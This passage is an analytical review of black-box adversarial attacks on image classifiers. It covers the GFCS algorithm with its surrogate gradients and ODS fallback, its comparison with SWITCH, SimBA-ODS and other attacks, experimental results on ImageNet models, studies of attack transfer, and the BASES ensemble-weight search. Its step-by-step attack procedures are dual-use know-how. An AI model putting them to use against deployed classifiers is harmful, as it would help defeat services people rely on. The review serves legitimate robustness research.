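4. If it isn't, subtract $\eta q$ from the current image instead, project and query again. Keep this image if the loss is higher.
5. After any success, put all the surrogates back into the pool. After a failure, leave the pool as it is. Go back to the first step until the victim's label changes or the queries run out.

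In symbols, the attacker moves from $x$ to $x'$ only if

$$x' = \Pi(x \pm \eta q) \quad\text{and}\quad L_v(x') > L_v(x)$$

where $L_v$ is the loss computed from the victim's scores. The right-hand side costs nothing, because the attacker already has the victim's scores for the current image.

If the $k$-th surrogate drawn is the first to help, the accepted step takes $2k-1$ queries when the plus sign works and $2k$ when the minus sign does. The fallback starts only after all $N$ surrogates have failed in both signs, which takes $2N$ queries, or 2 with one surrogate and 8 with four. Cai and colleagues later ran GFCS with 20 surrogates, which means the attacker must make 40 queries at a single image before drawing the first ODS direction.

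After every success, the attacker refills the pool and recomputes the surrogates' gradients at the new image, in case they are useful again. If none of them works, the attack uses another $2N$ queries before the next ODS draw. A large pool therefore uses more queries on hard images, but it also makes it more likely that one of the loss gradients works.

The strict acceptance rule ensures that the victim's loss never falls during an attack. But the attacker can get stuck, because it can't take a shorter step or accept a temporary drop in the loss, and can only try another direction.

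### The loss gradient as a choice of weights

The gradient of the margin loss and an ODS direction are both weighted sums of a surrogate's class-score gradients. The weights are 1, −1 and 0 for the margin loss and random for ODS. Lord and colleagues therefore describe the margin-loss gradient, their first choice of direction, as a special case of ODS, their second.

The same is true of targeted attacks, in which GFCS uses the log-probability of the target class. If $g_c$ is the surrogate's score for class $c$, differentiating $\log p_t$ gives

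$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla g_t - \sum_{c} p_c\, \nabla g_c$$

so the weight is $1 - p_t$ for the target class and $-p_c$ for every other class, where the probabilities are the surrogate's. Suppose a surrogate gives a photograph the probabilities 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck, and the attacker wants "truck". The weights are then −0.705, −0.259 and 0.965. All of them lie between −1 and 1, so a random draw could in principle have produced them.

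With 1,000 classes it practically never would. SimBA-ODS still relies on random draws from the start. GFCS can be described as SimBA-ODS in which the attacker, after each success, first tries one deliberate set of weights on every surrogate. Lord and colleagues built their code on the published SimBA-ODS code.

### The victim ranks, the surrogate differentiates

In an untargeted attack, the victim's ranking determines the original class $s$ and its rival $t$, even when a surrogate supplies the gradient. Taking the rival from each surrogate's own ranking could waste effort. Suppose the victim's scores are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, so dog trails cat by 1 and truck trails it by 3. A surrogate that ranks truck second would direct the attacker to the harder goal.

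Taking both classes from the surrogate would be worse. The attacker has been following the surrogates' gradients, so a surrogate will often misclassify the image before the victim does. Once the surrogate ranks dog above cat, its margin loss becomes "cat minus dog", and the gradient points back toward the original class. Testing the minus sign would correct this, but it would take one extra query per step.

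The victim's ranking can change during the attack. If truck overtakes dog, the attacker starts to push truck instead. The scores of the last accepted image reveal the change, so this takes no extra query. But the original class $s$ has to stay fixed when the attacker compares losses. If an implementation reassigned $s$ to whatever class came first, the query that put dog ahead of cat would yield a negative margin again, and the attacker might reject a successful image.

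An untargeted attack needs only two of the victim's scores, those of the original class and the highest-scoring other class. A service that returns only its top ten labels with scores would usually supply both. A targeted attack needs the target class's score, which such a service would normally omit at the start of the attack. The fallback needs no additional scores from the victim because it applies random weights to the surrogate's scores, all of which the attacker has.

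### Projection and image size

GFCS adds a projection to the SimBA-ODS loop, which Tashiro and colleagues wrote without a bound on the perturbation. When they compared SimBA-ODS with Square Attack, they counted an attack as successful only if the final perturbation was below a given length. Lord and colleagues object to this kind of scoring in general because it penalises SimBA for exceeding a limit it was not designed to respect. GFCS keeps every image it submits inside the bound, and it compares losses after projection to decide whether to accept a step.

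Surrogates with a different input size also need a resizing step. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while most of the usual surrogates expect 224 by 224. Many networks accept the larger image without an error because their pooling layers adapt to the input size. But a cat then appears about a third larger than it would at the training size, and the surrogate's features no longer match it well. Lord and colleagues found this flaw in some implementations of rival attacks.

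Their remedy is to put a resizing step in front of the surrogate and to treat it as the surrogate's first layer. They use bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its four nearest neighbours in the old image. This is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix $R$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, L(g(Rx)) = R^\top\, \nabla L(g)$$

Here $\nabla L(g)$ is the gradient with respect to the small image, and $R^\top$ spreads each of the gradient's values over the pixels that contributed to the average. The resulting gradient has 268,203 entries, and the attacker can add it directly to the victim's input. Lord and colleagues added the same step to the rival attacks before comparing them with GFCS.

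### The step length

The attack's only tunable parameter is the step length, which Lord and colleagues set to 2.0 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a step of this length changes each colour value by about 1.3 levels out of 255. The default in SimBA-ODS is 0.2. An attacker moving in a straight line needs 62 steps of length 0.2 to reach the usual l2 bound of 12.3, compared with 7 steps of length 2.0.

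Long steps have a drawback that the formula for a curved loss makes visible. Let $a$ be the slope of the victim's loss along $q$ and $k$ its curvature. Then

$$L_v(x \pm \eta q) \approx L_v(x) \pm \eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 k$$

If the loss were linear, $k$ would be zero and one of the two signs would always help unless the slope was also zero. If the loss bends downward, both signs fail when $-k \ge 2|a|/\eta$, so doubling the step length halves the curvature needed for both to fail. The best step length balances the number of steps against the number of failed tests and must be found by experiment.

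Lord and colleagues chose the step size with a small grid search on images outside their test set, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and the same three victim architectures as in their main experiments. They report that tuning the step size for each victim would have given better results, and that other values reduce the query count further but lower the success rate by about one percentage point. They kept 2.0 for every configuration. The reported query counts exclude the queries this search made to the victims, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar model would have to tune the step size on another model or guess. The guess may not need to be very precise, since one value worked for three different architectures.

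The step size does need to suit the norm. When Cai and colleagues adapted GFCS to an l-infinity bound, they called the step size the key parameter, tried six values from 0.0005 to 0.2, and chose 0.005. If every colour value moves by 0.005, each again changes by about 1.3 levels out of 255.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only four numbers and the victim model is linear. The model ranks cat first and dog second for the original image, and its margin, the dog score minus the cat score, is −2. The attacker doesn't know the margin's gradient, which is (3, −1, 0, 0). The step length is 0.5 and the l2 bound is 2.

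The attacker has two surrogates, which are also linear, so their gradients are the same at every image:

- Surrogate A has the normalised loss gradient (0, 0, 1, 0). Its product with the victim's gradient is 0, so a step along it changes nothing in either direction.
- Surrogate B has the normalised loss gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The product is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so a step of 0.5 raises the victim's margin by 0.9.

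Assume that the attacker draws A and then B in the first round, B in the second, and A and then B in the third. The attack then takes seven queries after the initial one:

| Query | Direction | Victim's margin | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plus A | −2.0 | rejects the step |
| 2 | minus A | −2.0 | rejects the step, draws B |
| 3 | plus B | −1.1 | accepts, refills the pool, draws B |
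| 4 | plus B | −0.2 | accepts, refills the pool, draws A |
| 5 | plus A | −0.2 | rejects the step |
| 6 | minus A | −0.2 | rejects the step, draws B |
| 7 | plus B | +0.7 | stops, because dog now leads cat |

The final perturbation is (1.2, 0.9, 0, 0). Its length is 1.5, so no step needed projection.

With other draws, the attack takes as few as three queries if B comes first every time and as many as nine if A does, with an average of six. The attacker keeps no record of which surrogate helped last, so it keeps testing A. Half of the expected queries go to A, even though A can't help in this example. In a real attack, A's gradient would change from image to image and might become useful later.

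B's gradient is 55 degrees from the victim's and has the wrong sign in the second coordinate, so each step gains 1.2 in the first coordinate but loses 0.3 in the second. An attacker who knew the victim's gradient would gain 1.58 per step and succeed in two steps instead of three. If B's gradient had pointed exactly the opposite way, the attacker would still have needed three steps, but would have wasted one query before each.

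### When both loss gradients fail

Suppose the same victim starts from a margin of −4 and the attacker draws B first in each of the first four rounds. The margin rises to −3.1, −2.2, −1.3 and −0.4. The perturbation is then (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0), which has length 2, so the attacker has reached the bound without success.

A fifth step along B would make the perturbation 2.5 long, and projection would shrink it back to where it was. A step along A would not help either, because any movement along the third coordinate makes projection shrink the useful part. More draws of A and B would change nothing, because −0.4 is the highest margin that any combination of the two can reach inside the bound. Moving along the victim's own gradient would lead the attacker to images inside the bound with a margin of up to +2.3.

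An ODS direction can get there because it uses B's class scores separately. Suppose that B's score gradients are (0, −0.6, 0, 0) for cat, (0.8, 0, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 0, 1) for truck. Subtracting the first from the second gives B's loss gradient, as it should. If the attacker now picks B and draws the weights 0.6 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.8 for truck, the ODS direction is (0.48, −0.36, 0, 0.8), which already has length 1. The attack continues as follows:

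| Query | Direction | Perturbation after projection | Victim's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | plus A | (1.55, 1.16, 0.49, 0) | −0.51 |
| 6 | minus A | (1.55, 1.16, −0.49, 0) | −0.51 |
| 7 | plus B | (1.60, 1.20, 0, 0) | −0.40 |
| 8 | minus B | (1.20, 0.90, 0, 0) | −1.30 |
| 9 | plus ODS from B | (1.72, 0.95, 0, 0.37) | +0.20 |

On the surrogate, this ODS direction raises the scores of all three classes. It helps on the victim because it corrects the sign of the second coordinate, which is wrong in B's loss gradient. The gradient of B's cat score shows that B does respond to that coordinate. Random weights let the attacker try other combinations of the same features.

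The draw was lucky. With the opposite weights, the minus step would have had the same effect one query later. With weights of −0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and nearly 0 for truck, the attacker would have got B's loss gradient again and wasted two queries. If all of A's scores depend on the third coordinate alone, every ODS draw from A also fails. After a failed draw, the attacker keeps drawing from the fallback and returns to the loss gradients only after a success.

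### How this differs from SWITCH

SWITCH also steps along a surrogate's loss gradient and tries the opposite direction if the victim's loss falls. In an untargeted attack, it also uses the surrogate to choose the rival class. In the first version of their paper, *Switching Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had already described a variant that responds to a bad step by picking another surrogate at random from a set of 13 or 15. They reasoned that an attacker who follows one surrogate for long may run into an obstacle that another surrogate's gradient would avoid. But the variant switches surrogates instead of reversing the gradient, and it takes the new surrogate's step without first checking that it helps. GFCS combines switching with reversing and tests every candidate.

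In the revised paper, Ma and colleagues dropped the random surrogates. When neither the surrogate gradient nor its negative works, SWITCH_RGF estimates the gradient numerically from random directions in the full image space. Lord and colleagues see this as the crucial weakness. The ODS directions of one surrogate span at most as many dimensions as there are classes, so on CIFAR-10 they reduce the search from 3,072 dimensions to at most 10.

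The size of the advantage depends on how much the networks have in common. For an Inception-v3 image, an estimate from 50 random directions has a typical cosine of 0.014 with the victim's gradient, compared with 0.032 for a single direction drawn uniformly from a coimage that contained the whole gradient. If the surrogate's coimage contained only 43% of the gradient, measured by length, a single direction would still match the estimate with about a twenty-fifth of the queries, since testing it takes at most two. These figures are only a guide, because ODS draws are not quite uniform over the coimage. If the two coimages overlapped only by chance, ODS would be no better than random noise.

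A random estimate does not depend on the surrogate, so SWITCH_RGF can make progress against a victim that has learned quite different features. GFCS has no step that is independent of the surrogates, and Lord and colleagues acknowledge that it relies entirely on the networks being similar. They suggest replacing the single ODS steps of its fallback with ODS-RGF, which estimates a gradient from several ODS directions at once. This would stay within the surrogates' coimages and should reduce failures, but would complicate the algorithm.

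Lord and colleagues say the choice of fallback makes a dramatic difference to the quality of the results. But they did not run SWITCH themselves, and the published results are hard to compare because the two papers share only one dataset, CIFAR-10, and used different l2 bounds on it (1.0 for the revised SWITCH and about 1.75 for GFCS). Their criticism also does not cover plain SWITCH, which involves no estimate and needed far fewer queries than SWITCH_RGF. The dimension count is a good reason to expect the ODS fallback to need fewer queries, but a direct test would have to change only the fallback in GFCS.

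## What the GFCS experiments found

In their main experiment, Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. For each classifier, they used 2,000 images that it classified correctly and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The usual l2 bound is 12.3 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but 16.4 for Inception-v3, whose input is larger. The attacker used either one surrogate (ResNet-152) or four (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2). Earlier papers on P-RGF, LeBA and ODS had used the same sets, so the competing attacks ran with surrogates that their own developers had chosen.

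The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, followed by the success rate. Two of the competing methods appear twice, once with their published settings and once with settings that worked better.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, published settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, settings of ODS-RGF | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
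| SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2.0 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | – | 27 (99.45%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

(LeBA has no entry for ResNet-50 because its code crashed before it had attacked all the images.)

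GFCS has the lowest median query count against every victim, but sometimes by a small margin. On ResNet-50 it beats SimBA++ by a single query, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference may be chance. On VGG-16 it beats LeBA by two queries. That comparison slightly favors LeBA, which first trained its surrogate on 1,000 other images, because the median excludes the queries LeBA made to the victim during that training.

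The gap to ODS-RGF is much larger, partly because ODS-RGF uses more queries per step. Its median query counts of 33, 44 and 77 are all multiples of 11, which is consistent with spending ten queries on each gradient estimate and one more on the result. An attack that works this way needs at least 11 queries even if its first step succeeds, whereas GFCS can succeed on an easy image after one or two.

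GFCS does not lead on success rate. Against Inception-v3, it failed on 28 of the 2,000 images, while LeBA failed on 11 and ODS-RGF on one. An attacker who wants to succeed on most images with few queries would choose GFCS, but one who needs to succeed on every image would do better with ODS-RGF, which has a median of 77 queries. The cumulative curves show GFCS clearly ahead at small query budgets, but by the end of the budget nearly all the attacks have succeeded on nearly all the images.

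With four surrogates, the GFCS median on Inception-v3 fell from 18 to 9 and the failures from 28 to 12. The competing attacks gained less on that model. SimBA-ODS with the long step went from 36 to 29, and ODS-RGF stayed at 77. On ResNet-50, the larger pool slowed the competing attacks. For example, ODS-RGF went from 33 to 44, and P-RGF with the better settings went from 16 to 24. This is probably because ResNet-152 is a deeper network from the same family as ResNet-50, whereas three of the four surrogates come from other families.

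### How much of the lead is tuning

Lengthening the step accounts for more of GFCS's improvement over SimBA-ODS than changing the algorithm does. When Lord and colleagues raised SimBA-ODS's step length from 0.2 to 2.0 and changed nothing else, its median query count on VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15, a factor of 7.8. GFCS, which tries the loss gradients first, reduced the median to 6, a further factor of 2.5. The split is similar on ResNet-50 (8.3 and 2.75) and Inception-v3 (7.6 and 2).

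P-RGF also improved greatly with the settings of ODS-RGF, a step of 0.5 and ten random directions per estimate. Its median fell from 128 to 48 on VGG-16, from 62 to 16 on ResNet-50 and from 282 to 90 on Inception-v3. With these settings, it beat ODS-RGF on ResNet-50 and trailed it modestly on the other two victims.

Lord and colleagues read the gain from longer steps as support for their thesis, because it suggests that surrogate directions were good enough to justify steps ten times as long as earlier attackers took. That seems right for SimBA-ODS. For P-RGF, the better settings included a *shorter* step, so its gain must have come from using fewer queries for each estimate. This fits a different part of their argument, that careful estimation is often not worth the queries it takes.

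These results partly support the claim that simplicity wins. SimBA-ODS with the long step is even simpler than GFCS, and it beats every gradient estimator in the table on all three victims, which is good evidence that a low median doesn't require numerical estimation. The evidence against the other elaborate methods is weaker. LeBA beats the tuned SimBA-ODS on both victims where it ran, and SimBA++ beats it on ResNet-50. Neither LeBA nor SimBA++ appears with alternative settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have improved with better defaults. GFCS, by contrast, had its step length chosen on the same three architectures, though on other images. Overall, the results suggest that the simple attack does at least as well as the complicated ones on the typical image and somewhat worse on the few hardest.

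### The attack without its fallback

To separate the two halves of GFCS, Lord and colleagues also ran it with loss gradients only. The table compares the success rates.

| Victim | One surrogate: gradients only | One surrogate: GFCS | Four surrogates: gradients only | Four surrogates: GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.55% | 99.90% | 98.65% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 99.85% | 96.50% | 99.95% |
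| Inception-v3 | 38.25% | 98.60% | 80.20% | 99.40% |

With one surrogate and no fallback, the attack ends the first time neither the surrogate's loss gradient nor its negative raises the victim's loss, because the image hasn't changed and the surrogate would only supply the same gradient again. On 58.55% of the VGG-16 images, ResNet-152's gradient or its negative raised the victim's loss at every step until the label changed. The median query counts on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 stay at 6 and 4 without the fallback, because more than half of the images never need it. On Inception-v3, the attack without the fallback fails on at least half of the images.

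The low medians on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are thus due entirely to the loss gradients. The fallback's contribution shows only in the success rates, where it is large. With one surrogate, gradients alone failed on 829 of the VGG-16 images, while the full attack failed on 2.

More surrogates can partly replace the fallback. With four surrogates, the attack gets stuck only if eight tests in a row fail at the same image. The 98.65% on VGG-16 may be partly due to the closely related VGG-19 in the pool, just as ResNet-152 had done best against ResNet-50. Inception-v3 had no close relative in either set, and one image in five still needed the fallback.

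A scatter plot shows how the two halves of the attack interact. Each point is an attacked image, plotted by the number of queries spent on loss gradients (horizontal) and on ODS directions (vertical). A dense row of points lies along the bottom, at roughly one to ten gradient queries and few or no ODS queries. For images outside this row, the attack typically spent about ten times as many queries on ODS directions as on loss gradients. With four surrogates, far fewer points lie outside the row.

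Lord and colleagues write that GFCS seldom reaches the state in which all loss gradients have failed and it needs its fallback. Measured by the share of images that needed the fallback at least once, this is true for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with four surrogates, but not for Inception-v3 with one surrogate, where the share was 61.75%.

They also attribute the remaining failures to the fallback, since SimBA-ODS fails on a few images when used alone. The results with one surrogate fit this explanation well. On Inception-v3, SimBA-ODS with the long step failed on 30 images and GFCS on 28. With four surrogates, however, SimBA-ODS succeeded on all 2,000 Inception-v3 images, while GFCS failed on 12. Those 12 failures must be related to trying the loss gradients first. The gradients may quickly take the image to a poor spot at the edge of the allowed region, or the attack may run out of queries because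 it tests the whole pool again after every success, which takes up to eight queries each time.

### Directions fixed in advance

An attacker might not need surrogates during the attack. Perhaps they could compute a good set of directions beforehand and reuse it on every image. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on many images, and the original SimBA uses directions that don't depend on the image.

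Lord and colleagues tested this with a variant called SimBA-PCA. For each image in a sample, they computed the gradient of a randomly chosen class's score. They then made these gradients the columns of a matrix and took its singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered so that the first $k$ reproduce the collected gradients as well as any $k$ directions can. SimBA tries the directions in that order and uses the victim's scores to choose their signs. For comparison, they built a second set of directions in the same way from the raw images, and also ran SimBA with single pixels and with the wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform. All the variants used the same projection.

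The directions built from gradients clearly beat those built from raw images. The image-based directions in turn beat single pixels, so the main patterns of variation in photographs have something in common with what the victim model responds to. But the gradient-based directions did no better than the wave patterns, which require no surrogate and were sometimes slightly ahead. Lord and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned set of waves is probably about as good as a fixed set of perpendicular directions can get.

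GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of these variants, which the paper takes as evidence that image-specific information is probably necessary for such low counts. But the comparison changes two things at once, because a GFCS direction both depends on the current image and targets a particular pair of classes. SimBA-ODS directions also depend on the image but don't target a particular pair, and the method's median query counts of 11 to 36 with the long step suggest that adapting to the image accounts for most of the reduction in queries.

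### Targeted attacks and other victims

For the targeted test, Lord and colleagues chose a random target class for each of 1,000 images and gave the attacker four surrogates. They compared GFCS only with SimBA-ODS, because their ODS-RGF was built on the public P-RGF code, which supports only untargeted attacks. GFCS kept a considerable advantage over SimBA-ODS.

In the targeted attacks, however, GFCS relied more on its fallback. More than half of the images needed it at least once, so loss gradients alone would have failed most of the time, even with four surrogates. This is plausible, because transfer generally works much worse for targeted attacks. Still, the surrogates' loss gradients were enough to produce the one prescribed class out of 999 for a large minority of images. The test is weak evidence of how GFCS compares with elaborate methods, because SimBA-ODS is a component of GFCS and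 not an independent method.

They also repeated the untargeted attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with an l2 bound of 5.0 instead of 12.3. The wider bound had hardly constrained the typical attack on ResNet-50, which took four queries and so could move the image by at most 8, in steps of length 2.0. Two and a half such steps in a straight line reach the tighter bound. GFCS was again the fastest at small budgets, but with one surrogate, both it and SimBA-ODS levelled off at a slightly lower success rate than some rivals, including ODS-RGF. Both methods test one direction at a time with a fixed step, and this weakness starts to matter more under the tighter bound.

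On CIFAR-10, Lord and colleagues attacked a 110-layer ResNet with a 20-layer ResNet as the surrogate. Every method succeeded on every image well within the 10,000-query limit, and GFCS was the fastest. The result shows that the surrogate can be much smaller than the victim, but it provides little evidence about transfer between different designs because both networks belong to the same family.

The last victim was an adversarially trained Inception-v3, attacked using 800 images and four ordinary surrogates. GFCS was again the most efficient attack. But the victim's developers had trained it only on attacks that take a single gradient step, and they acknowledge that multi-step attacks break it when the attacker has full access. GFCS also takes several steps. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with only scores and surrogates can exploit this known weakness, but not how well GFCS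 would work against models trained on PGD.

### Do the networks learn similar functions?

GFCS gets every direction from the surrogates, so Lord and colleagues argue that it could not work this well unless surrogates and victims had learned similar functions. They find this similarity more striking because researchers designed these architectures as alternatives to one another, not imitations.

Some of the success is weak evidence that the surrogates resemble the victim. If the victim's loss is close to linear over one step, trying both signs of a random direction would also make progress most of the time. The evidence for similarity is the size of the gains, because random steps of length 2.0 could not change the label within six queries. Large gains don't require nearly identical gradients, though. The surrogate gradients that worked well for Ma and colleagues on CIFAR-10 were on average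 76 to 84 degrees away from the victim's, so such networks are more similar than chance would produce but far from being the same function.

Nor does a shared response to pixels imply that the networks work alike inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make this precise with a small model. A network first turns the image $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and then computes its output as a weighted sum:

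$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

If one network has the representation $\phi(x)$ and the weights $w$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$, another network with the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$ gives the same output for every image, because the matrices cancel. Every pixel perturbation therefore transfers perfectly between the two networks.

Suppose the attacker instead perturbs the representation by adding $\delta$. The original network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the rebuilt network's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the original, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{H}$, or 0.044 for a representation of 512 numbers. The attack is as likely to help the rebuilt network as to harm it.

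Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks as on those they were made for. But perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though they occasionally had partial success at the earliest layer tested.

Lord and colleagues equate shared vulnerability with "learning similar feature responses". Their GFCS experiments support this well if a feature is a direction in image space that moves the class scores, but they provide no evidence about features that a network represents internally. Measures of internal similarity don't closely track how well attacks transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that similarity scores based on layer activations barely varied between a set of convolutional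 networks (mean 0.45, standard deviation 0.05), while the success of transferred attacks varied significantly.

The other limit is the choice of networks. All the victims and surrogates in the GFCS experiments are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, among them many transformers, which divide the image into patches and let each patch draw on information from the others. They ran PGD on each network and counted how often the result fooled each of the others. Their score is the logarithm of this percentage, averaged over both directions:

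- Two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points score 4.23, which corresponds to about 69% of attacks transferring.
- ResNet-50s trained with different methods, such as other data augmentation, score 3.27, or about 26%.
- The average pair among the 69 architectures scores 2.73, or about 15%.

Of the design choices Hwang and colleagues examined, whether a network is convolutional or a transformer mattered most for this score. When they grouped the networks by similarity, ResNets and the standard vision transformers fell into separate clusters. They tested pure transfer, which understates how useful a surrogate is to an attacker who can check each step. Still, the results suggest that GFCS was tested on surrogates and targets that are highly similar.

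Lord and colleagues propose looking for cases where GFCS stops working, since these would identify networks that have learned distinct responses. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) may have found one in *GreedyPixel*, where they ran GFCS with a ConvNeXt surrogate, a newer convolutional design that borrows from transformers. Within 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 71.5% of images against a VGG-19, 42.2% against a ResNet-50 and only 24.0% against a vision transformer.

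These rates are far below the 98% or more in the original experiments, but other conditions had changed too. Wang and colleagues used an l-infinity bound of 4 steps out of 255, a quarter of the usual one. The surrogate was probably adversarially trained, because their own attack relies on such surrogates and they gave every attack the same one. The order of the victims isn't clean evidence either, because it was the same for BruSLe, an attack without surrogates that changes a few pixels by any amount. BruSLe averaged 391 queries on the VGG-19, 913 on the other victim and 1,509 on the transformer.

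GreedyPixel goes through the image pixel by pixel, normally in an order determined by a surrogate, and tests all eight ways of shifting the three colour values fully up or down. On the ResNet-50, under the same bound and budget, it succeeded on 60.0% of images with the ConvNeXt's ordering. With a random ordering and no surrogate, it succeeded on 54.9%, still more than the 42.2% of GFCS.

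## 2022: searching over ensemble weights

In GFCS, each query tests a single step along a direction from one surrogate. BASES, which Cai and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, uses all the surrogates for every query. The attacker builds a complete perturbation on the whole ensemble and submits the finished image to the victim. If it fails, the attacker builds another with slightly different weights on the surrogates. (These are ensemble weights, one number per surrogate. The trained weights inside the networks never change.)

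The attacker therefore searches over ensemble weights instead of directions in image space. With 20 surrogates, the attacker adjusts 20 weights instead of 150,528 colour values, and only 19 of the weights can vary freely because they must add up to 1. The search needs several surrogates, since a single one always yields the same perturbation. Cai and colleagues also expect an image that fools many different surrogates to be more likely to fool the victim.

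### The inner level: one perturbation for given weights

With Cai and colleagues' flipped sign, the attacker wants the margin loss to fall. For a target class $t$, the loss on surrogate $f_i$ is

$$L_i(x) = \max\left(\max_{j \ne t} f_i(x)_j - f_i(x)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target class needs to be. For given weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the inner level looks for the image

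$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(x')$$

The procedure that produces it, which Cai and colleagues call a perturbation machine, is ordinary PGD on the weighted sum:

1. Start from an initial perturbation $\delta$, which is zero for the first query.
2. Compute every surrogate's loss gradient at $x + \delta$ and add the gradients up, each multiplied by its weight.
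3. Move every colour value by $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and project the result back inside the bound:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta - \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \nabla L_i(x+\delta)\right)\right)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until PGD has taken $T$ steps, then output $x + \delta$.

The usual setting is an l-infinity bound of 16 out of 255 and ten PGD steps. With a step size of 1.6, a colour value reaches the bound only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Cai and colleagues tried step sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 times 1.6 and chose 3 times, or 4.8, which lets a value reach the bound in four steps. They explain that larger steps leave more values at the bound, which makes the attack succeed more often.

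Once a surrogate scores the target class ahead of every other class by $\kappa$, its loss stays at the limit $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero. The remaining steps then depend only on the gradients of the surrogates that the attacker has not yet fooled by that margin.

### Adding up losses, logits or probabilities

An attacker can combine surrogates at three points. BASES adds up their losses. The alternatives are to average the logits and compute one loss from the average, or to average the probabilities and take the logarithm:

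$$\text{logits: } L\left(\sum_i w_i f_i(x)\right) \qquad\qquad \text{probabilities: } -\log \sum_i w_i\, p_{i,t}(x)$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target class.

Suppose the attacker wants "truck" and has two equally weighted surrogates. Surrogate A has logits of 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and surrogate B has 1, 4 and 0. The average logits are 3.5, 2.5 and 0. Cat has the highest average, so an attacker who averages logits pushes the cat score down on both networks. This doesn't help on B, where dog has the highest score. An attacker who adds up the losses pushes down cat on A and dog on B.

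Averaging probabilities has a different weakness, which shows in the gradient:

$$\nabla\left(-\log \sum_i w_i\, p_{i,t}\right) = -\sum_i \frac{w_i\, p_{i,t}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,t}}\; \nabla \log p_{i,t}$$

Each surrogate's influence is proportional to the probability it gives the target. If A gives "truck" 1% and B gives it 0.01%, then A has 99% of the influence at equal weights, and the attacker nearly ignores B, which is harder to fool. Raising B's weight by a tenth would increase its share only from 1.0% to 1.1%, so adjusting the weights would be a poor way to search.

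Earlier work on transfer attacks had favoured averaging logits. In Cai and colleagues' targeted test on 100 images, with VGG-19 as the victim, summing the losses did at least as well as the alternatives. Summing losses is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't require the surrogates to share a list of classes, since each surrogate only has to supply a loss. Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, made little difference.

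### The outer level: one weight at a time

The outer level looks for the weights whose perturbation works best on the victim:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; L_v\left(x^*(w)\right)$$

Each evaluation of $L_v$ takes one query and a full run of the inner level. Cai and colleagues search as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the weight $1/N$, run the inner level and query the victim. This is the equal-weight query, a pure transfer attack.
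2. If it fails, pick a surrogate $n$, either in a fixed cycle or at random.
3. Make two copies of the weights, one with $w_n$ raised by $\eta$ and one with $w_n$ lowered by $\eta$. Rescale each copy so that its entries add up to 1.
4. Run the inner level for both copies and query the victim with each result. Stop if either succeeds.
5. Otherwise keep the weights and the perturbation that gave the lower victim loss, and return to step 2.

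In the conference version, the attacker compares only the two new images. If both are worse than the previous one, the attacker still moves to the better of the two, whereas in GFCS it would reject both. The attacker updates after every two queries, while estimating the slope for all 20 weights by finite differences would take 40 queries before the first update.

With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05, and Cai and colleagues set $\eta$ to a tenth of that, 0.005. The raised copy has one weight of 0.055 and 19 of 0.05, which add up to 1.005. The table shows the rescaled weights alongside invented victim losses.

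| Query | What the attacker changes | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Each of the others | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 1.20 |
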